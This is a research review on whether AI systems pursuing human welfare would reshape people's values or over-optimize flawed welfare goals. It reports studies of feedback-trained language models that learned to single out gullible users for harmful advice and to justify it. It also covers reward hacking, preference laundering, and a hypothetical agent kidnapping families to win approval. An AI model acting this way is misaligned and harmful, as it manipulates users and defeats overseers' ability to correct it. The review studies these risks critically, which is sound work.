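| Real-time | The person's values at each moment | Lower expectations (14 to 13) | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
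| Final | The values the person ends up with | Lower expectations (18 to 12) | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial | The values the person starts with | Improve lives (14 to 10) | Can lock in values the person would outgrow |
| Natural shifts | The values the person would have had without the system | Improve lives (14 to 10) | Gives up on helping values improve further |
| Constrained real-time | Current values, which must develop as they would have without the system | Neither | Often allows only inaction |
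| Myopic | Current values, looking one step ahead | Improve lives (7 to 5) | Allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Improve lives | Designers must decide what is correct |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Improve lives | Often allows only inaction |

The constrained standard rules out better food, because residents would get used to it and expect more. Unambiguous desirability accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values, then discards plans that are not Pareto-efficient. It works well here because better food scores higher under all the residents' possible standards. When the standards conflict, it may rule out every plan except doing nothing.

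Fixed standards seem to work well in the care home case, but they have problems in others. A therapy chatbot that served a client's initial values might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he was bound to question later. Serving initial values can also change a person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial values would push him to become a poet and remain one.

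In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Under his original values, Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he then scores each later exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his real-time scores will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible sets of values and can't return to the first after changing. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises real-time scores and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

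Planning less far ahead does not remove the problem, because some influence brings immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but reduces trust later. Existing methods already resemble the riskier standards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow the real-time standard, and training on people's ratings of finished answers roughly follows the final one.

### Patients whose standards have moved

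Illness can change people's standards without any system steering them. According to *Response shift in results of patient-reported outcome measures*, Breetvelt and Van Dam noticed about three decades ago that patients with cancer and other diseases kept reporting as much happiness as healthy people, which was more than their healthcare providers had expected. The researchers suggested that the patients had adapted by changing the internal standard they used to rate themselves.

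Researchers call this *response shift*. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three forms, which might look like this in a woman with cancer:

- **Recalibration:** she used to give 8 out of 10 to a day in the mountains, and now gives it to a day without nausea.
- **Reprioritisation:** seeing her grandchildren now matters more to her than being able to walk far.
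- **Reconceptualisation:** she used to think a good life meant achievement, and now thinks it means peace.

The care-home residents have only recalibrated. Reconceptualisation is the clearest case of a change in what someone thinks a good life is, but the patients' ratings do not show that it occurred. The patients might have recalibrated, or they might have been as happy as healthy people. As *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* explains, if someone's standard changes between two ratings, the difference between the ratings reflects both that change and any real change in what is being rated.

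One check is to ask people to rate the earlier period again by their present standards. The care-home residents would now rate the first period 9 instead of 5, which would show that their standards had changed. The check depends on people remembering the earlier period accurately.

*The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* describes response shift as a better score that comes from adapting rather than from doing better. That distinction is too sharp for happiness, because a patient who has adapted may really feel better. The same review mentions the "disability paradox", the finding that disabled people report a much better quality of life than others expect. Calling this a paradox assumes that the others are right, but disabled people know more about their own lives.

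Philosophers worry about a related change, *adaptive preferences*, in which people fit their wishes to what is available. The usual illustration is the fox who decides the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman who has never had the chance to study may sincerely say she does not want to. If a system treats her answer as final, it will never offer her a course, and her continued lack of interest will seem to confirm that judgment.

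### Models that learned to win approval

Experiments with language models provide evidence on another part of the loop, namely whether a system trained on people's approval learns to influence those people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

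In one test, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. When all the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to do so. When only 2% did, it learned to recognise those users from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and it still gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. When the experimenters had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being.

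Another test came closer to the full loop. Simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and those who did it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic, and they did not test real people. The simulated users' rules for giving approval also stayed the same. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses people already have, but not that it can change their ideals.

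Real conversations suggest that the incentive exists outside simulations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by telling someone that her partner was toxic and that she must leave. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

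Training directly on these ratings could therefore reward the risky behaviour. A reward model that Anthropic trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither encouraged nor discouraged this behaviour much on 360 artificial prompts. In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no user whose value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. But their method could detect this only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation, so it would miss anyone who was content with the change.

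### What chatbots do to their users

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the most informative trial for this question in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder towards users. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, while another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

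At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warm versions also became sadder about conversations ending and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Across all versions, 23% of users showed growing attachment while liking the model less, similar to the way wanting and liking separate in addiction. Four weeks with a warm model made no discernible difference to emotional or social health.

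The evidence for wanting is somewhat indirect, because the trial measured sadness when conversations ended. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. But the trial did find a change in how users of warm models classified the AI. They moved about 14 points towards seeing it as a friend rather than a tool, though on average they still saw it as more of a tool.

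Other studies of loneliness and well-being have mixed results, partly because they examine different products:

- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a tool designed to support students' well-being. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but slightly faster among students with the tool, who also gained slightly more sense of belonging.
- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, though chatbot users reported more desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.
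- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. This was not a randomised trial, so people whose lives were getting worse may have relied on the chatbot more.

None of these studies shows that an AI system changed what people take happiness to be. They measured how people felt, how attached they were and what they wanted from AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. A study could test for such a change by asking people, before and after months of use, whether various described lives are happy. Some of those lives would need to have conflicting features,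 such as being calm but without friends, and a control group would need to judge the same lives.

### Growth and manipulation

Such a study would still not show whether a change was welcome. Suppose a lawyer who lives for excitement learns from her assistant to value calm, and a care-home resident learns from the system to expect little. Both become more satisfied. The lawyer's new ideal is not a defect, since many people already hold it, but the resident seems to have lost something.

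Requiring endorsement beforehand would protect the resident, who would hardly agree to expect less so that the home could save staff time. But the lawyer might also refuse if she thinks calm is for people who have given up, and the test would then block a change she would later be glad of. The test would still allow some lowering of expectations, because a dying man might ask for help to stop hoping for a cure.

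Later endorsement does not separate the two cases, because the lawyer is glad that she slowed down and the resident is glad that he stopped fretting about outings. Most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, also still expressed belief in them rather than regret. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study, most people with AI partners thought the effect on them was positive. One man said that his AI companion had helped him manage stress, and that he had stopped taking medication and left therapy, but his approval alone cannot show whether that was progress.

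How the change happens is more revealing. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support human agency, deducts five points for directly pressing users to abandon a stated value and three for subtly steering them away from it. The lawyer's assistant could pass by explaining its reasons and suggesting a month of quiet evenings that she could end at any time. The care-home system would fail if it hid the possibility of outings.

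But the care home system might pass if it told the resident only true facts about worse homes. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) therefore judges influence by whose interests it serves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to describe a system that appears to serve a user's wishes after shaping them to suit its own objectives. The term fits the care home system, which lowers expectations because that is the easiest way to raise its score.

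*Constructive Alignment* would limit how far and how quickly a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to a baseline such as a human tutor's influence. Such a limit would slow both changes, and might restrict the lawyer's more, because she is replacing one ideal with another while the resident is only lowering his standards.

It seems better to remove the system's incentive to change people while leaving them free to change. If the care-home system used the expectations residents would have had without it, it would gain nothing by lowering them. However, the lawyer's assistant would also get no credit for the lawyer's growth. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's values cover how those values change, which their present model cannot express directly. The lawyer could then agree to be persuaded by good reasons but not worn down. The resident could agree to expect less if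 the home really had no money for outings, but not if it was just cheaper to change his mind.

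## Whether a welfare goal keeps its meaning under strong optimization

Even a system with no incentive to change people's standards can do harm by pursuing those standards too hard. Suppose its concept of happiness misjudges one life in a million. A psychologist could use that concept for a whole career and never notice a mistake. But if the system searches a billion possible lives for the highest-scoring one, it will misjudge about a thousand. If a few of those get absurdly high scores, the system will always pick one of them.

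Under strong optimization, the size of a welfare concept's errors matters more than their frequency. If the concept were never wrong by more than half a point on a ten-point scale, the highest-scoring life would be within a point of the best one available, however long the search went on. A concept used as a target needs to avoid large errors even in cases nobody has met, as well as being right about the cases people usually meet, which is enough for a description.

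### Goals that leave something out

A goal that is correct about everything it includes can still cause large errors if it is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that people care about and a robot whose goal includes only J of them. More of any attribute is better for people, and the robot's score always rises with the attributes in its goal. Each attribute uses limited resources and has a lowest possible value.

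They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its goal will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimizing.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the goal, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. With starting values chosen for illustration and a minimum of zero, optimization might go like this:

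| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Anyone who evaluated the system midway would call it a success.

An attribute's minimum might be tolerable, so this result alone does not mean disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. An unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the second condition. Armstrong relies on them to keep the loss from compromising between readings small, but they also increase the loss from omissions. A person's last friendship is worth far more than a little extra pleasure, but an optimizer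 whose goal omits friendship will give up that friendship for the pleasure.

The model assumes that attributes trade off against each other. In real life, a good night's sleep improves mood, health and patience together, so a system that pursued only mood would do a lot of unintended good until such gains ran out. The theorem also doesn't cover a goal with an upper limit, such as making people fairly happy and then stopping.

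### Three readings with the same gap

Having several interpretations of welfare does not help if they all omit the same feature. Suppose a system can use 12 units of effort to treat a depressed woman, and each unit raises one feature of her welfare by a point. Her welfare depends on pleasure, life satisfaction, friendship and continuity of identity (keeping her memories and character). The system has one interpretation that counts pleasure, one that counts life satisfaction and one that counts friendship, but none that counts continuity of identity.

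The table compares a plan that gives three units to each feature with a plan that gives four units to each of the first three and none to continuity.

| How the system combines its readings | Balanced plan | Plan without continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | **12** |
| Product (same ranking as the sum of logarithms) | 27 | **64** |
| Lowest reading | 3 | **4** |
| Smoothed worst case (k = 1) | 1.9 | **2.9** |
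| Largest regret (lower is better) | 9 | **8** |

The second plan is better on all three readings, so every rule ranks it higher and Pareto efficiency rules out the first. The woman would end up cheerful, satisfied and sociable, with no memory of her children. This outcome doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because the system could divide any effort it puts into continuity among the other features and raise every reading.

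The system might preserve some of a person's continuity if her friendships depend on it, since people who forget their friends tend to lose them. It would then preserve as much of her memory as those friendships needed, unless finding her new friends was easier. A detector that looks for disagreement between readings of the welfare goal would not help, because the readings agree in this case.

Armstrong's penalty for untypical situations could help, provided the system's model of the world represents continuity even though no reading counts it. In a similar remedy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain on its goal is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

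Their other remedy is for people to update the goal regularly, so that it always contains the attributes they currently care about most. This provably helps if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the woman's treatment took 20 sessions, her family might notice after the second that she was forgetting things and add memory to the goal, which they couldn't do in time if the treatment were a single operation.

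### Over-optimization in language models

Researchers have measured this effect in language models. In a standard experiment, which Leo Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. The experimenters train a smaller proxy model on the gold model's choices, then optimize a language model for the proxy's score. The gold score rises at first but eventually levels off or falls.

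Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further optimization can usefully go when the proxy learns from more data. They derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from, and K measures how far optimization has moved the language model from its original behaviour. Optimizing harder helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, the system risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

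The experimenters tested the data part of the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The formula fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though with the smallest proxy they could not distinguish it from growth in proportion to log M. If the formula holds, adding data is an inefficient remedy, because doubling √(log M) means raising M to its fourth power, which takes 600 comparisons to about 130 billion. The experimenters also used the gold model to find the best stopping point, which can't be done for human welfare because no one has a gold model of it.

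The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model, and in methods that only select among finished answers.

### Why more reward models help only so much

One defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers that only some of them score highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea. The system can use the lowest score from any model, or deduct points when the scores differ. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that, without more information about unfamiliar answers, such ensembles reduce over-optimization but do not eliminate it.

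Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles beat single reward models. The ensembles worked better when their members had differed since pretraining, the earliest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this mathematically. If J models each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their average score has variance

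σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

When the correlation ρ between the models' errors is 0.5, ten models are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to about two, because adding models removes the errors they make separately but not the ones they share.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores cannot reveal a shared error. If every model overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were really two points better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, but noise in an outside measure can look like a shared error even when there is none. They suggest comparing two outside measures whose mistakes are unrelated. For the woman in treatment, these might be tests of her memory and the impressions of an old friend.

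Encouragingly, their theory also implies that the amount by which an ensemble overrates its chosen answer grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. But this assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, and a designer would most need to know whether that holds for an unfamiliar kind of life.

### Images that please a model

Most of these experiments searched only among answers that a language model might plausibly write. A search without that restriction can produce much stranger results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes images that researchers adjusted pixel by pixel to maximise AI models' expressed preferences. The images look like noise to people, but the models described them as showing kittens, hearts and smiley faces.

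These images concern AI models and are not evidence about human welfare. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) points out that the researchers claim to have measured only "functional" pleasure and pain and take no position on whether the models have conscious experiences.

Optimizing readable text instead of pixels gave very different results. One model's favourite passage described sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and the company of friends. In both cases the researchers optimized the inputs using only the models' choices between options, but the inputs also made the models describe themselves as happier and respond more positively. The Center for AI Safety takes this as a sign that the measures share something underlying. However, three of the measures rose together in response to images in which people can see nothing pleasant, which is a reason for caution about relying on agreement between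 them.

### Means mistaken for ends

A goal can also fail when it includes every feature but treats some means as ends. Money is useful for what it buys, and a smile at a new neighbour is often the first step towards a friendship. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding a means even slightly can lead to the worst available outcome.

Their example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant step worth −1, and a high-value goal that the agent can reach only occasionally. In a version about money, a man works an overtime shift he dislikes to pay for a visit to his daughter abroad. The visit is worth 50 points, and he can make it once every 100 days. Suppose the system learns the correct reward for everything except overtime, which it scores at 1 instead of −1.

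| Plan | True average per day | Average on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days only | 0 | 0 |
| One shift and one visit every 100 days | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Overtime every day | −1 | 1 |

A system that maximised the learned reward would have him work overtime every day and never see his daughter.

Systems can easily pick up this error from people's choices. If the man chooses a shift over an evening at home because he is saving for the trip, a standard method of learning rewards will infer that he likes the shift. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the standard method can learn a reward that reflects how promising each step is rather than how good it is in itself.

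The danger arises when the real reward is rare and a step towards it is easy to repeat. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist their compulsions for a minute, since a cured patient would stop coming. A companion robot could likewise encourage a shy man to smile at strangers every day without ever helping him get to know one. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but the ladder example suggests the problem is wider.

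### How much a goal would have to specify

Designers could correct each of these mistakes once they found it. The trouble, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is that there may be too many to find. They consider a highly capable agent with a fixed goal that judges only outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls well below what an untrained agent would achieve by flailing about harmlessly. To avoid catastrophe, the goal must contain at least

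d / p

bits of information about what people want. Here d grows with the difficulty of singling out a safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome if it tried. A small p raises the requirement because designers don't know which outcomes will turn out to be possible, so the goal has to be right about a great many of them.

The conclusion depends heavily on the values of d and p. If d were 4 bits and p one in a billion, the goal would need half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues think a realistic figure could be millions or billions of terabytes.

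The theorem's relevance also depends on how far values generalise. The basic version assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version groups outcomes into clusters, where values generalise perfectly within a cluster but not between clusters, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could stay just as large. But concept extrapolation is meant to extend values between clusters. For example, someone who objects to cruelty to people has a reason to object to cruelty to beings nobody has met yet. The theorem is therefore a good argument against listing safe outcomes, but a weaker one against Armstrong's programme unless the extensions are unreliable.

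They also prove that an agent with limited power can do better than the untrained one even if its goal contains very little information, provided the goal is well chosen. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but it does not specify the right amount of power.

### Whether extrapolation is enough

Armstrong told AXRP that he sees concept extrapolation as the "very center" of alignment, and in 2026 he called value generalisation necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. He doesn't think human values derive from a single well-defined function. He therefore accepts that no theory guarantees success, but also holds that a system can succeed by finding any of a family of "adequate, and survivable" extensions rather than one exact target.

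He thinks getting a good reading among the candidates is harder than choosing between them. If a system's candidate readings include both happy people and videos of happy people, most of the problem is already solved. He regards asking a human to choose as a stopgap for present systems.

Armstrong is also fairly optimistic about finding the good reading. The reading about videos fits the training best, but a system with a decent model of the world should find it much easier to connect those videos to real people being happy than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers could rule out wireheading, the next strongest candidate might be roughly what they wanted. Armstrong gives about a 40% chance that some formula can identify wireheading well enough, and says he has not proved the rest of the argument.

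Critics think the next candidate might be "what looks happy to humans", the interpretation that best predicts labels when labellers make mistakes. This interpretation would be hard to rule out because it concerns real people and gives sensible answers in ordinary cases. A powerful system that pursued it would become very good at convincing people that others were happy. At the extreme, the system might fill the world with scenes that would satisfy a rater who watched for 15 seconds, even if no raters were left.

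Armstrong's best answer is that the system need not settle on one reading. People constantly distinguish seeming happy from being happy, and language models learn from text full of that distinction, so a system should be able to learn both readings. The critics can reply that a system can learn a concept without pursuing it. Its designers may no longer be able to change its goal by the time it understands happiness better than they do.

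Steven Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that adjusting an AI's desires too much or too little is dangerous. He imagines an agent whose training keeps adjusting its desires to match a reward function. If the adjustment goes on too long, the desires will also fit the function's loopholes. For example, an agent rewarded for human approval might kidnap people's families to get it. If the adjustment stops early, the agent keeps a desire for something like "human flourishing", a concept that will splinter in new conditions.

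Byrnes thinks people underestimate this second danger because "flourishing" is largely another word for "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their whole moral sense, and this makes the concept itself seem to extend well to new cases. An agent without human social instincts would have only the learned associations, and might make mistakes that people would find blatant.

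One reader replied that language models already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, and that much of morality comes from culture, which a machine can learn. For example, few people before the eighteenth century had anything like utilitarian intuitions, yet some people now feel them strongly. Byrnes had anticipated the point about unfamiliar cases, arguing that the strange cases given to language models resemble the science fiction that is plentiful in their training text, whereas the modern world would have been truly unfamiliar to an ancient Egyptian.

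The models' answers are good evidence that a machine can have a usable concept of flourishing, and they count against the most pessimistic version of Byrnes's argument. They are weaker evidence about a system that searches for whatever scores highest under its own concept of flourishing. Such a system could give sensible answers to every question people thought to ask and still greatly overrate some life nobody had asked about.

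Byrnes offers no complete solution, but he observes that people learn compassion mostly from others who are physically present and do not unlearn it when those others are out of sight. This bears on Armstrong's approach because a system pursuing human welfare could similarly revise its concept of happiness only when it had good evidence, such as direct contact with the people concerned. It would not revise the concept based on situations where it could neglect someone without consequences.

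### What the techniques need from one another

For Armstrong's techniques to protect the woman in treatment, four things would have to be true:

- **A good reading is among the candidates.** At least one reading must count her memories and character, and must value them for themselves.
- **It has few spurious rivals.** If a thousand arbitrary readings share the weight, a compromise will give her identity almost nothing.
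- **Caution begins in time.** The system must recognise the treatment as unfamiliar before carrying it out, and while people can still stop it.
- **Consultation is honest.** It must tell her plainly what she would lose, and accept an answer that lowers its expected score.

If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only 41% of the time. That figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because one technique can compensate for another's failure. Caution gives people time to notice a missing feature, and consultation can add it to the candidates. But the failures are unlikely to be independent. If the system has no way to represent continuity of identity, no reading will count it, the treatment may look familiar, and the system won't mention it when consulting people.

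In that case, the system might discover the omission by asking the woman what she would be unwilling to lose, if it asked before beginning the treatment and could understand her answer. Asking her to choose between pleasure, satisfaction and friendship would not reveal it.
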